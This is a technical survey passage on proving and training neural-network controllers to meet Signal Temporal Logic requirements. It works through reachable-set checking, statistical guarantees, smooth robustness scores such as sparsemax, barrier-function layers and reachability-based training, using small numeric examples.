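Classical model checking compares every possible execution of a discrete model with the specification, as Manganaris and colleagues explain. A continuous plant has uncountably many trajectories, so a tool cannot check them one by one. *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) instead checks the formula against a sequence of reachable sets. The sequence includes a set for each time point and one for each open interval between two time points, so a proof also covers what happens between samples.

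Their method translates STL into a second logic, reachset temporal logic. A basic statement in this logic is that every state in a given set satisfies a condition. "Eventually within two time steps, p" becomes five such statements, one for each of the three time points and the two intervals between them. Proving any one of the five proves the formula.

Within an interval, a tool uses the same test for "at some moment" and "at every moment". The set for the interval shows where a trajectory could be but not when, so the tool must allow for the trajectory staying at any one of those states throughout. If a vehicle crosses a line halfway through an interval, the tool can confirm the crossing only at the next time point. Shorter steps reduce this delay.

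Conditions that refer to the same moment stay together in the translation. On the set [0.5, 1], the tool checks whether each state satisfies at least one of "x is at most 0.8" and "x is at least 0.7". Every state does, so the tool can settle this case, which interval STL could not.

Requirements that combine conditions at different moments need more care. For example, a robot may have to satisfy "charging now and at the gate one step later, or charging one step later". If it is charging now on every trajectory, and one step later it is at the gate on some trajectories and still charging on the others, then every trajectory satisfies the requirement. A word-for-word translation into a condition on the reachable set would fail, because it would need the whole set to be at the gate or the whole set to be charging one step later. Roehm and colleagues first rewrite the requirement as two conditions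 that must both hold, as they do here: the robot is charging now or one step later, and one step later it is charging or at the gate.

They prove that the translation is sound. It is also complete for formulas that refer only to time points and whole intervals, meaning that if the test fails, some choice of states from the sets violates the formula. But that choice need not be a real trajectory. In the drifting example, the values 0.9, 0.5 and −0.9 belong to the sets at steps 2, 3 and 4, and all miss the goal. In the real system, 0.9 is followed by 0.4, not 0.5. Any method that uses only these sets has to allow for such a sequence, so a better way of evaluating the formula would not help.

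Roehm and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle that must cover a distance of 10 within 2 s and keep its speed at 10 or more until it does. CORA took 3.8 s to compute the reachable sets, and checking the formula took another 0.15 s. This requirement suits the method because a vehicle that has covered the distance stays beyond it, so at some moment all trajectories have covered it. The method leaves the system unchanged, whereas an older approach combines the system with an automaton that monitors the formula. Roehm and colleagues say that this combination typically becomes too large to analyse.

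A tool doesn't always need the sets for the whole horizon. If the small loop only had to bring |x| to 0.6 or less within 3 steps, the set at step 2, [0.25, 0.5], would already prove it. The method in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) therefore updates the verdict while the reachability analysis is running and stops when the verdict is final.

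Their logic has four truth values instead of three so that it can distinguish two causes of an open verdict. In the first case, the analysis has not gone far enough. After two steps, the small loop has not yet brought every trajectory down to 0.3, but it may do so at the next step. In the second case, a set already computed is inconclusive. If x must be at most 1.2 after one step and the computed set is [0, 1.5], later sets cannot show whether the requirement holds, so the tool needs a tighter set for that step.

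### Turning the formula into a network

The methods so far evaluate the formula on sets that no longer record which state leads to which. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, keep that information by making the formula part of the network. Their construction depends on the fact that four ReLU neurons can compute a minimum exactly:

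min{a, b} = 0.5 (ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)).

For the scores 0.05 and 0.5 from the worked example, this gives 0.5 × (0.55 − 0 − 0 − 0.45) = 0.05. Changing the last two minus signs to plus signs gives the maximum, 0.5.

For "always" and "eventually", the network compares numbers in pairs over several rounds, as ScanSTL does, so its depth grows only logarithmically with the trajectory's length. The formula determines every weight, so the network needs no training.

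A second network computes the trajectory from the start state. It unrolls the closed loop and copies each earlier state forward through the layers, so that all the states are available at the end. Together, the two networks take a start state and output the robustness of its trajectory, which a network verifier can then bound over the start set.

For the drifting plant, the combined network computes the largest of the five numbers 0.3 − |x₀ − 0.5k|, where x₀ is the starting state and k runs from 0 to 4. An exact analysis shows that this function's range over [1, 2] is [0.05, 0.3]. The trajectories don't have to reach the goal at the same step, because the network takes each trajectory's best margin before the verifier searches for the worst starting state.

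Hashemi and colleagues used a verifier based on star sets, which resemble zonotopes but put linear constraints on the symbols. The exact version splits every neuron whose sign is uncertain, and the approximate version relaxes those neurons. The first two problems below require the system to reach a region within a time window while avoiding two other regions. In the cruise control problem, whenever the distance falls below the safe distance, it must exceed the safe distance by 2 within three steps.

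| Problem | Steps | Exact score range | Time | Approximate score range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
| Three state variables | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s |
| Cruise control | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |
| Cruise control without air drag | 53 | 17.09 to 38.96 | 139 s | 17.09 to 38.97 | 5.5 s |

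The approximate version was much faster, but it proved only the cruise control requirements, where the margin is large. That margin also suggests that the recovery rule was never triggered. If the cars did get too close, the distance would have to rise to about 18 above the safe distance within 0.3 s to give a score of 15.9.

More complicated formulas took longer to prove. For a small artificial plant, proving that it visits two places in order took 78 s, while three places took 1,955 s and four took 2,369 s. When Hashemi and colleagues moved the last time window one step later, the exact range became −0.33 to 0.10. Because the analysis is exact, the negative lower end shows that some starting states violate the formula.

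Splitting the start set into 25 parts made a harder problem manageable. A controller with three hidden layers of 30 neurons had to steer a linear plant with two state variables into a series of shrinking regions over 60 steps. The exact analysis proved this for all 25 parts. Individual parts took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes, and the total was about 4.3 hours.

These proofs apply to discrete time and require the plant to be linear or a ReLU network. For the nonlinear plants, Hashemi and colleagues trained a network on at least a million simulated transitions and verified the loop with that network in place of the plant. The result therefore does not cover the difference between the network and the original equations. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) adds an error term to the plant network at each step but assumes that a bound on this error is already known.

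*RampoNN* also replaces ReLU with polynomial activation functions, for which tight bounds are easier to compute. It uses the bounds on the score to sort groups of trajectories into safe, unsafe and uncertain, then discards the safe groups and searches the others for an actual violation. The controllers in its tests are conventional control programs, whose many branches would otherwise make the search too large.

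### Proof from samples

Simulations can prove a property if there is a bound on how far neighbouring runs can drift apart. Hashemi and colleagues use this approach for networks with other activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent. They compute a Lipschitz constant L for the score, so moving the starting state by a distance d changes the score by at most Ld. If the score is at least r at every corner of a box and the box's diagonal is shorter than r/L, the score is positive throughout the box.

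In the drifting example, L is 1 and every start has a score of at least 0.05. Dividing [1, 2] into 25 intervals of width 0.04 therefore satisfies the condition, and 26 simulations prove the requirement for every start.

Finding a small enough L is difficult for larger systems. In a test with two state variables, Hashemi and colleagues began with four squares, none of which passed. They cut each into four, and 8 of the 16 smaller squares passed. They cut up the other 8 again, and all the pieces passed. The whole proof took 90 seconds. For a quadrotor with six state variables, they divided the start set into 64 parts, most of which took about 40 minutes each. For general nonlinear differential equations, their bounds on L were too large for the test to be conclusive.

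### Statistical guarantees

If no proof can be found, conformal prediction can still use sampled robustness scores to bound the probability that a run satisfies the formula. It does not require the plant's equations or the controller's weights. Suppose an engineer draws 99 starts at random from some distribution, simulates each one and records its robustness score. A new start from the same distribution adds a hundredth score. Before anyone looks at the scores, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that the new one is lower than all the others is at most 1 in 100. If the lowest of the 99 recorded scores is positive, the engineer reports that the next run will satisfy the formula with probability at least 99 per cent.

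More generally, the new score is at least as high as the k-th lowest of n recorded scores with probability at least 1 − k/(n + 1). A probability of 99.9 per cent requires at least 999 runs, regardless of how many state variables the system has.

The argument assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint probability. Runs drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the plant behaves differently from the simulator, if the starting states in real use follow a different distribution, or if the engineer tunes the controller on the runs later used as evidence.

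The probability also refers to the sampling and the new run together. In the first section's example, x had to be at most 0.49 after two steps, and starts above 1.96 failed. If starts are spread evenly over [1, 2], 4 per cent of them fail. All 99 random runs would still pass 1.8 per cent of the time, and the engineer would then report a 99 per cent chance of success for a controller that succeeds only 96 per cent of the time.

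A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee separately bounds the risk that a run fails and the risk that the sampled runs were misleading. For example, if 688 independent runs all pass, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of runs fail. *pacSTL* (2025) combines such guarantees with interval STL. It estimates reachable sets from data and passes them through the interval rules. If the sets contain the whole trajectory with a certain probability, the resulting interval contains the trajectory's score with at least that probability. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies conformal prediction while the system is running.

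A proof covers every permitted start, however rare. A statistical guarantee allows a small share of failures and doesn't identify which starts fail. If something in real use keeps pushing the small loop's start above 1.96, every run fails, even though the guarantee was correct for evenly spread starts. Even with a failure rate of 1 per cent, a vehicle that performs a manoeuvre a thousand times will break the requirement ten times on average.

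## How can the STL score train a controller?

The robustness score of a run depends on the controller's weights, so training can change the weights to raise it. If engineers know the plant's equations, a program can calculate how the score changes with each weight by working back through the score, the plant and the network. Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a typical procedure:

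1. Draw starting states at random from the start set.
2. Simulate the closed loop from each start with the current weights. Such a simulated run is a rollout.
3. Compute the robustness of each rollout, average the scores, and subtract a small penalty for the effort that the commands require.
4. Calculate how the result changes with each weight. This calculation, backpropagation, applies the chain rule from the last step of the run back to the first.
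5. Change each weight slightly in the direction that raises the result, and return to step 2.

Replacing the two weights of 0.5 in the small example with a trainable number θ shows what step 4 computes. For positive states the command is u = −θx, so x' = (1 − θ)x, and a trajectory starting at x = 2 reaches 2(1 − θ)³ after three steps. At θ = 0.5 this state is 0.25, and the requirement "eventually within 3 steps |x| is at most 0.3" has a score of 0.05. Increasing θ lowers the final state at a rate of 6(1 − θ)² = 1.5 and raises the score at the same rate. Changing θ to 0.51 should therefore add about 0.015 to the score, and the new score is indeed 0.065.

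Training a controller to maximise the STL score requires no examples of good runs. An alternative is to solve an optimisation problem for many different starts and train a network to imitate the solutions. Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks*, object that building a dataset of these solutions takes a long time and may be infeasible, because the optimisation problems are non-convex. They instead give their network the STL formula as an input and train it to raise the average score over random starts and random formulas. They aim for a single controller that can follow a new requirement without retraining.

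### Long rollouts

After 50 steps the state is 2(1 − θ)⁵⁰, and its sensitivity to θ has magnitude 100(1 − θ)⁴⁹. At θ = 0.5 this is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 1.5 after three steps. At this θ, each step of the loop halves any change in the state, so backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 0.5 for each step it passes through.

A tiny gradient is a problem only if the run doesn't already meet the requirement. Suppose x has to be at least 0.1 at step 50. The score is −0.1, and any θ between 0 and 0.058 would satisfy the requirement. One step of ordinary gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers θ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so training makes no progress. In an unstable loop, the gradient can instead become very large. If each step multiplied changes by 1.5, a change at the start would grow by a factor of about 640 million in 50 steps, and a small update could send the run far off course.

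Controller dropout, which Hashemi and others proposed for long horizons, interrupts these products. At randomly chosen steps, it replaces the network's command with a stored number, so no derivative passes through the network there. At those steps in the small example, a change in x carries through x' = x + u at full size instead of being halved. If the network is active only at the first of the 50 steps, the computed sensitivity has magnitude 2. It has the right sign and is large enough to move θ, but it isn't the true derivative because it ignores how the later commands would change.

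Plants that switch abruptly cause another problem. For example, a car's controller may use a timer that resets when the car stops, and the state has no derivative at the reset. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) replaces each such switch with a steep but smooth blend of the two modes during training.

### One moment at a time

Minimum and maximum operations restrict the gradient in a different way. They make a formula's robustness depend on one predicate at one time step, so the gradient comes only from that predicate at that step, however long the run. The "eventually" score from x = 2 is the margin at step 3, so small changes to the margins at steps 0, 1 and 2 do not affect it.

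This makes training jerky. Suppose a robot passes too close to one obstacle at step 10, with margin −0.20, and to another at step 30, with margin −0.19. An update that moves the path away from the first obstacle may push it towards the second. Step 30 then becomes the worst moment, and the next update may undo the previous one.

When a specification contains "or", the gradient improves only the option that currently scores best. If a robot may go through either of two gates and the untrained controller steers it nearer to the left one, every update moves its path closer to the left gate, even if the right gate would be better.

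### Smooth scores

Most training methods therefore use smooth robustness, which replaces minimum and maximum by functions that depend on all their inputs. The usual choice for the maximum of the margins z₁ to zₘ is log-sum-exp,

(1/k) ln(e^(kz₁) + … + e^(kzₘ)),

where k is the sharpness. As k grows, the result approaches the true maximum. The minimum uses the same function with both signs reversed.

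Log-sum-exp is never below the maximum and can exceed it by up to ln(m)/k, so it can give a positive score to a trajectory that violates the specification. From x = 2.6, the small loop produces 2.6, 1.3, 0.65 and 0.325, which narrowly misses the goal |x| ≤ 0.3. The true "eventually" score is −0.025, but log-sum-exp with sharpness k = 2 gives +0.23.

Higher sharpness reduces the error. Meng and Fan use k = 500, which limits the excess to 0.008 for 50 margins. But the gradient then comes almost entirely from one step again. In the example, step 3 receives 60 per cent of the gradient at k = 2 and almost all of it at k = 500.

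Such errors occur in realistic problems. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) studies a wheeled robot that must stay out of a red disc until it reaches a green one within a two-second window. One path cuts 0.015 m into the red disc before the window opens. The "until" score is a maximum over 21 candidate times, and the early violation limits all of them to the same value, −0.015. Log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum most when its inputs are equal, so the smooth score is +0.024.

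Subtracting ln(m)/k from the log-sum-exp maximum makes it a lower bound on the true maximum, and the log-sum-exp minimum is already a lower bound on the true minimum. A positive score from this shifted version therefore proves that the run satisfies the formula, but a negative score no longer proves a violation. For example, the run from x = 2 satisfies the "eventually" requirement with score 0.05, but the shifted version with k = 2 gives −0.33.

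Damera and colleagues construct another lower bound from sparsemax, a way of computing weights that Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016. For a maximum, this method chooses non-negative weights p that add up to 1 and make

p₁z₁ + … + pₘzₘ − (γ/2)(p₁² + … + pₘ²)

as large as possible, then adds γ/(2m) to the result. Without the penalty, all the weight would go to the largest margin. The penalty spreads the weight over the margins close to it, and those below a certain threshold receive exactly zero. The result lies at most γ/2 below the true maximum, however many margins there are.

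The scores below are for the run from x = 2.6, with a sharpness of 2 and γ = 1.85. These values give sparsemax the same worst-case error as the shifted log-sum-exp.

| "Eventually" score | Value | Gradient share, steps 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.025 | 0, 0, 0, 100% |
| Log-sum-exp | +0.23 | 1, 8, 31, 60% |
| Shifted log-sum-exp | −0.46 | 1, 8, 31, 60% |
| Sparsemax | −0.40 | 0, 4, 39, 57% |

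The arithmetic-geometric mean preserves the sign of the score but not its size. In a version that Damera and colleagues test, "always" gives the geometric mean of the margins if they are all positive. Otherwise it gives minus the average violation, counting satisfied steps as zero. For "always x is at most 2.5", the run from x = 2 has margins 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.25. The true score is the smallest margin, 0.5, but the geometric mean is 1.36, so it can't be read as a safety margin. The run from x = 2.6 breaks the limit by 0.1 at step 0 only, and averaging over the four steps gives −0.025. If the run had a thousand steps, the same single violation would give only −0.0001.

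Some formulas remain hard to train on even with smoothing. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to plan a robot's path from camera images, with an STL score in the loss. It leaves out "not", "until" and nested temporal operators. According to the paper, the alternating minimum and maximum operations in "until" make the gradients too irregular for stable learning, and "not" reverses the direction of improvement.

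### Violations in a long run

Spreading the gradient over many moments is a drawback when most of them are harmless. Suppose a robot cuts into a forbidden zone for 10 steps and then waits just outside it, where its margin is higher than during the violation by half the permitted error of the smooth minimum. Log-sum-exp gives the violating steps 51 per cent of the gradient if the robot waits for 100 steps, but only 9 per cent if it waits for 10,000. The rest goes to the harmless waiting steps. Sparsemax gives the violating steps all of the gradient in both cases.

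Damera and colleagues measured this on a simulated robot arm with seven joints that shares a table with a person. The arm must stay out of the person's reaching zone until it has picked up a part, but it overshoots into the zone for about a third of a second and then waits. Lengthening the task from 10 to 80 seconds changed the gradient share of the violating moments as follows:

| Smooth score | 10 s | 80 s |
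|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp, plain or shifted | 21.6% | 3.6% |
| Geometric and arithmetic mean | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| Sparsemax | 100% | 100% |

They then optimised the arm's torques from 16 such starting plans with a true score of −0.05. With sparsemax, the median plan satisfied the formula after one update on the 10-, 20- and 40-second tasks. With shifted log-sum-exp, it took 4.5 updates on the 10-second task and 17 on the 40-second task. A generalised mean with steeper exponents was as quick as sparsemax, but after 100 updates on the 40-second task its median score was 0.014, compared with 0.172 for sparsemax.

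Sparsemax gives lower scores than shifted log-sum-exp when several moments are equally bad, so it rejects more runs that satisfy the specification. At 40 seconds, 3 of 32 plans never reached a positive sparsemax score. Moments beyond the threshold also have no influence on the score, so the optimiser can't detect when one is about to become critical.

These experiments optimise one plan at a time and do not train a network. Sparsemax also does not address vanishing gradients in the rollout. It ensures that the score's gradient reaches the moments that violate the specification, but the derivatives must still pass back through every earlier step of the plant and controller.

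### From one run to many starts

Training has to combine the scores from many starting states into one number, and a plain average can favour a controller that fails from some of them. Suppose controller A scores 2 from one starting state and −0.5 from another, while controller B scores 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so averaging favours A, even though A fails from the second state and B succeeds from both.

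Meng and Fan cap each score at 0.5 before averaging. A then gets 0 and B still gets 0.25. If the average reaches the cap, every sampled start satisfies the formula. If the average is below the cap, the ranking can still be wrong. For example, four starts with scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1 average 0.35 even though one fails, which ranks them above four starts that all pass with 0.1.

Meng and Fan's network predicts a sequence of commands from the current state. The robot carries out the first command, and the network then predicts a new sequence. They tested this on six tasks, including driving through junctions, steering a ship and moving a robot arm. They report satisfaction rates 20 to 40 per cent higher than the next best method on ship tracking and robot navigation, the two tasks they single out as hard. The method did about as well as reinforcement learning on tasks with simple plants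 or simple formulas. It also chose commands 10 to 100 times as fast as methods that solve an optimisation problem during the run.

These results measure the trained network together with a backup policy, which searches for a better sequence whenever the predicted one violates the formula. Meng and Fan acknowledge that their loss cannot guarantee that the learned controller always meets the requirement.

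### Controllers with memory

The correct command can depend on what happened earlier. A robot that must visit a charging point before its goal may pass the same spot twice, once on the way to the charger and once on the way to the goal. A controller that reads only the current position gives the same command both times. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore let the command depend on all states so far. In practice, many researchers use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step.

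*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares controllers with and without memory. A robot had to reach one region within 5 s and return to another between 5 and 10 s, while avoiding three obstacles. Both controllers succeeded in the four runs shown. The one without memory returned around the far side of an obstacle, and its commands jumped sharply. The one with memory, a recurrent network, took a shorter way back with smoother commands.

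Serizawa and colleagues address a difficulty that memory doesn't remove. In one of their examples, a vehicle has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The best path passes to the right of the obstacle when the vehicle starts at an angle of 0° or 30°, and to the left when it starts at 60°. Somewhere between 30° and 60° the best path changes abruptly, and a single network has trouble learning the paths on both sides of that change.

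They address this by solving the optimisation problem for many random cases, grouping the resulting paths by similarity, and training a separate recurrent network for each group. A classifier selects which network to use based on the start and the obstacles.

The test vehicle has five state variables and two inputs, force and torque. Within 25 steps it must pass through at least one of two intermediate regions and reach a goal, while avoiding two obstacles of random size and position. The method found four groups, and each network had one layer of 32 units. With the same amount of training data, the four networks succeeded in 183 of 200 new cases (91.5 per cent) and a single recurrent network in 160 (80 per cent). In the runs that Serizawa and colleagues show, the single network always used the same intermediate region, which made the route too long to finish in time from some starts.

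### Constraints inside the network

Including the STL score in the loss trains a controller towards meeting its requirements but doesn't guarantee that it will meet them. BarrierNet, a network layer that Liu and colleagues adapt to STL, restricts which commands the controller can output. It is the last layer of the network, and at every control step it solves a small optimisation problem to select, from the commands that meet a set of constraints, the one closest to the earlier layers' output. This problem is differentiable, so training can backpropagate through it.

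The constraints come from barrier functions, which must stay at or above zero. Consider the plant dx/dt = u, which starts at x = 2 and must bring x down to 0.3 within 3 s. One can impose a falling ceiling of 2.1 − 0.6t, which starts just above the state and reaches 0.3 at the deadline. A run that stays below the ceiling meets the requirement. Let b be the distance between ceiling and state. The barrier constraint says that b may shrink at a rate of at most pb, where p is a positive multiplier, so b never reaches zero. For this plant it becomes

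u ≤ pb − 0.6.

At the start, b = 0.1. With p = 1, the command can be at most −0.5, so the layer changes a network output of −0.2 to −0.5 and leaves −1 unchanged. With p = 5, the limit is −0.1, so the layer also leaves −0.2 unchanged. The multiplier p therefore determines how early the layer starts changing the network's commands.

A poorly chosen ceiling can leave the controller with no permitted command. Suppose the robot cannot accept commands below −0.6, and the ceiling starts at 3.3 and falls by 1 per second. If the robot idles at first, it will soon need a command close to −1 to stay below the ceiling, and the optimisation problem will then have no solution. Yet a steady command of −0.6 from the start would have brought the state to 0.2 by the deadline.

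Liu and colleagues train the network to avoid such dead ends. One part of the network sets the height and slope of each ceiling from the starting state, another proposes commands, and a third adjusts the multipliers during the run. The training score covers the STL task, the limits on the commands, and a condition that keeps the optimisation problem solvable. The method works only for formulas without "or", "until" and nested temporal operators, and the target regions must be smooth and convex, such as discs.

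In the main test, a robot with four state variables has 5 s, or 50 control steps, to reach two regions in order and avoid two obstacles. Its commands set its acceleration. Liu and colleagues compared several versions, each with three fully connected layers in every part:

| Controller | Highest average training score | Ten runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| Network without barriers | Usually below the others | Several cross an obstacle |
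| Barriers, multipliers fixed during a run | 0.45 | Several cross an obstacle |
| Barriers, changing multipliers | 0.6 | All satisfy the task |
| The same, with solvability in the score | 0.7 | All satisfy the task |

The last version also succeeded in ten runs with a different vehicle model, over 6 s with three obstacles. Ten runs are few, though, and a controller that fails from a quarter of all starting points would still pass ten random tests about 6 per cent of the time.

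In theory, the barriers guarantee that the controller satisfies the STL task as long as the optimisation problem stays solvable. The controller with fixed multipliers also had barriers, but several of its runs still crossed an obstacle. The theorem assumes continuous control, but the robot updated its command every 0.1 s, and Liu and colleagues note that violations can occur between updates. They also included the solvability condition only as part of the training score, so nothing enforces it from a new starting state.

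### When the plant is unknown

Backpropagation through a rollout needs derivatives of the plant's equations. Engineers who have only the real machine, or a simulator they cannot differentiate, can instead use reinforcement learning, which needs only observed runs and their rewards. The literature sometimes uses "reinforcement learning" for both approaches. For example, Liu and colleagues call their method model-based reinforcement learning, although it backpropagates through the plant's equations.

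The simplest STL reward is 1 for a run that satisfies the formula and 0 for one that doesn't. This reward is sparse, since every run scores 0 until one succeeds by chance. Robustness gives more information because it distinguishes a miss of 0.2 from a miss of 1.7. But it is known only at the end of the run, and the learner still has to find out which of perhaps 50 commands determined the score. Rewarding the current margin at every step would give quicker feedback, but the sum of the margins is a different objective from the minimum or maximum that robustness uses.

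For simple formulas, a running score solves this problem. For "eventually |x| is at most 0.3", let m be the best margin so far, and let the reward at each step be the increase in m. Starting from x = 2, m takes the values −1.7, −0.7, −0.2 and 0.05, so the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their sum is 1.75, which is the final score minus the first margin. The starting state fixes the first margin, so the commands that maximise the total reward also maximise the score if the learner doesn't discount later rewards.

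The learner must then receive m as well as x. At x = 1, a run that has already visited the goal has nothing left to do, while a run that hasn't must continue towards it. Given only x, the learner would have to assign both situations the same value. Formulas with several parts need a running score for each part, or a record of which parts are complete.

Liu and colleagues mention several other ways to apply reinforcement learning to STL. One divides the task into stages and rewards completing each one. Another treats the formula as a constraint and computes a lower bound on the probability of satisfying it.

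Meng and Fan chose direct training partly because rewards can be sparse and ambiguous, which leads to unexpected behaviour. Their comparison gives the direct method an advantage, because it uses the plant's equations and model-free reinforcement learning does not.

### What a high score can hide

A higher score isn't always better control. The margin for being inside a disc is largest at its centre, so a controller that maximises robustness drives to the centre even if touching the edge would be enough. In four of the test cases that Serizawa and colleagues list, both of their controllers satisfied the task and the single network scored higher, but it reached the goal less directly:

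| Case | Score, single network | Score, four networks | Distance cost, single | Distance cost, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 173 | 121 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 166 | 117 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 169 | 117 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 188 | 123 |

The distance cost sums the vehicle's distance from the goal over all steps. A penalty on effort or distance can correct detours, but too strong a penalty removes the margin by which the path satisfies the formula. When Damera and colleagues minimised effort and required only a non-negative score, the mean-based scores produced paths that barely satisfied the formula.

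A controller can also satisfy an if-then requirement by never triggering its condition. For example, a car that never drives to the junction satisfies "Whenever the car enters the junction, it must have stopped first." The formula must also require the car to get through the junction, or training may produce a controller that stays away because that is the easiest way to score well.

A high training score also doesn't guarantee that the controller succeeds from starts that nobody simulated. In the first section's example, where x had to be at most 0.49 after two steps, the ten passing runs have an average score of 0.13, yet every start above 1.96 fails. The lower bounds from sparsemax and shifted log-sum-exp don't change this, because they only ensure that a run with a positive score satisfies the formula. Even a loss of zero shows only that the sampled starts succeed. To cover the whole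 start set, engineers have to freeze the weights and then prove that the controller satisfies the formula from every start.

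## How can reachable sets train a controller?

A loss computed from a reachable set can detect failures that did not occur in any simulated run. In the first section's example, all ten runs stayed within the limit of 0.49 after two steps, but the reachable set extends to 0.5. If the command is u = −θx, the top of the set is 2(1 − θ)², which falls at a rate of 2 as θ rises from 0.5. Raising θ to 0.51 lowers the top to 0.48, and every starting state then meets the requirement.

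For a larger controller, engineers have to decide what to measure on the computed sets and how to change the weights to improve that measurement. Loose bounds on the sets can distort both the measurement and the choice of weight changes.

### What the loss measures

Chaudhury and colleagues enclose the states at each step in a box and add up several penalties. The overlap penalty is the product of the lengths by which the box and an obstacle overlap along each axis. In the competition's navigation task, the obstacle is the square between 1 and 2 on both axes. A box that extends from 1.8 to 2.6 horizontally and from 1.5 to 2.5 vertically overlaps it by 0.2 and 0.5, so the penalty is 0.1. If training moves the box 0.2 to the right, this penalty falls to zero and no longer affects the weights.

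The gradient of the overlap is also zero when the controller's reachable sets don't yet touch the goal, so overlap alone cannot train the controller to reach it. The loss therefore also includes the distance from the centre of each box to the centre of the goal, summed over all steps.

Another term is the volume of each box, the product of its widths. This term favours controllers whose sets a fast verifier can bound tightly. But volume can be a misleading measure of size. A box 10 long and 0.001 wide has a smaller volume than a square with sides of 0.2, but it could reach much further into an obstacle.

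An optional invariance term penalises changes in the boxes' bounds late in the run. If the box computed for the next step lies inside the current box, the system can never leave the current box, so a calculation over a few steps covers unlimited time.

Engineers have to balance these terms by hand. Chaudhury and colleagues use six weights for a quadrotor, ranging in magnitude from 0.05 to 500. For a wheeled vehicle, the published weights are −15 for obstacle overlap and 20 for goal overlap. Training minimises the loss, so these signs would reward collisions and are probably swapped.

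### How the bound shapes the controller

Training lowers the computed loss, which can differ from the true loss. For example, suppose the plant x' = x + u has the controller u = −θx and the start set [1, 2], and the loss is just the set's width. Each step multiplies the true width by 1 − θ, so the true loss is lowest at θ = 1, which sends every state to zero in one step.

Interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent and adds their widths, so the computed width is multiplied by 1 + θ instead. Minimizing this width gives θ = 0, which means no control. Linear bounds keep the relation between x and u, so the factor is 1 − θ and minimizing the width gives θ = 1.

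Adding a goal term reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the loss is the distance of the set's centre from zero after three steps, plus λ times the set's width. Interval arithmetic computes the centre correctly, as 1.5(1 − θ)³, but gives a width of (1 + θ)³. Minimising the sum gives these controllers:

| λ | Best θ with intervals | True largest state after three steps | Best θ with linear bounds |
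|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.45 | 1 |

Giving width more weight in the loss makes the controller weaker. At θ = 0.5, a small increase in θ lowers the true top of the set at a rate of 1.5 but raises the interval top at a rate of 2.25, so the two kinds of bound improve in opposite directions.

A loose bound can still lead training to the right weights. From the start set [−1, 2], both neurons of the small controller receive inputs that span their kinks, and zonotopes give a width of 3 − 5θ/3 for θ between 0 and 1. This computed width is smallest at θ = 1, where it is 1.33. The true width is also smallest there, at zero. Training therefore depends more on how the error changes with the weights than on how large the error is.

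### Estimating the gradient from verifier runs

In 2021, many verifiers were complicated programs that could not compute derivatives. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate them. They shift the controller's weights by a random perturbation p in both directions, run the verifier to compute the reachable sets for both versions, and divide the difference between the two losses by 2p. In the small example, the top of the set after three steps is 0.2653 at θ = 0.49 and 0.2353 at θ = 0.51, so the estimated slope is −1.5, which agrees with the exact derivative.

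Estimating gradients by perturbing the weights works with any verifier, but it becomes slow as the number of weights grows. A network with four inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and two outputs has 4,610 weights, counting biases. Measuring the effect of each one separately would take 9,220 verifier runs per update. Randomly perturbing all the weights at once needs only two runs, but the estimate is noisy because it tests only one direction in weight space.

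Wang and colleagues tried two measures of progress. The geometric measure uses the size of the overlap when the reachable set touches a region and the squared distance to the region when it doesn't, so it gives a direction for improvement in both cases. The other measure treats the final set and the goal as uniform distributions and uses the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

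The geometric measure for the goal becomes positive as soon as the computed set touches the goal, even if most trajectories miss it. So after training, Wang and colleagues divide the start set into parts and keep those for which the verifier proves the whole specification.

They compared their controllers with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a simple cruise control problem, a car had to avoid coming too close to the one in front and then settle at a larger distance. The other problem was an oscillator with two state variables. Success rates are from 500 random starts:

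| Problem | Training | Updates | Safe | Reached goal | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | DDPG | 13,600 | 99.8% | 99.8% | Unknown |
| Cruise control | Verifier in the loop | 62–64 | 100% | 100% | Proved |
| Oscillator | DDPG | 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | Unknown |
| Oscillator | Verifier in the loop | 55–65 | 100% | 100% | Proved |

For the oscillator, the proof covered the entire start set with the Wasserstein measure, but only 60 per cent of it with the geometric one.

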